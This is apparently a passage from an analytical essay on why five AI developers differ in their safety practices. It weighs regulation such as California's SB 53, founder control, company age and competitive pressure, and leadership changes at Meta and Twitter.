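Regulation probably explains much of what Meta has done. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Meta told the institute, in nearly the same words, that it was developing a channel for staff to report such dangers. The institute also noted that all five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

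The differences among the five developers can't be due to the law, since much the same rules apply to all of them. xAI published a framework too, but reviewers found that it didn't bind the company. A law that requires a framework will get companies to publish one, but whether they use it still depends on their leaders or on a regulator who checks.

Founder control probably makes a leader's views matter more, for better or worse. Musk controls xAI, Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a majority of its general votes. These three companies have both the highest and lowest scores, as one would expect if control let founders follow their own theories of safety. Altman and Hassabis answer to boards or parent companies they don't control, and their companies score in the middle. With only five companies, though, this pattern could easily have arisen by chance.

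Age and competitive position matter as well. xAI was less than three years old when its safety staff left, and was struggling to catch up with older rivals. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who had fallen behind took more risks. Meta complicates this explanation. It was also behind, and spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems before releasing Muse Spark, yet it published more about safety than before. Meta also has enormous profits from advertising, so it can afford a safety team even in a bad year.

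Following one company through a change of leader would be more informative than ranking five companies once, because the products, investors and laws mostly stay the same. Meta between 2025 and 2026 is hard to interpret because its chief scientist, its main AI division and the laws it faced all changed at about the same time. Twitter's change of owner in 2022 is clearer evidence that a leader's priorities affect an internal watchdog, but the new owner, Musk, had voiced fear of AI far more publicly than the executives he replaced.
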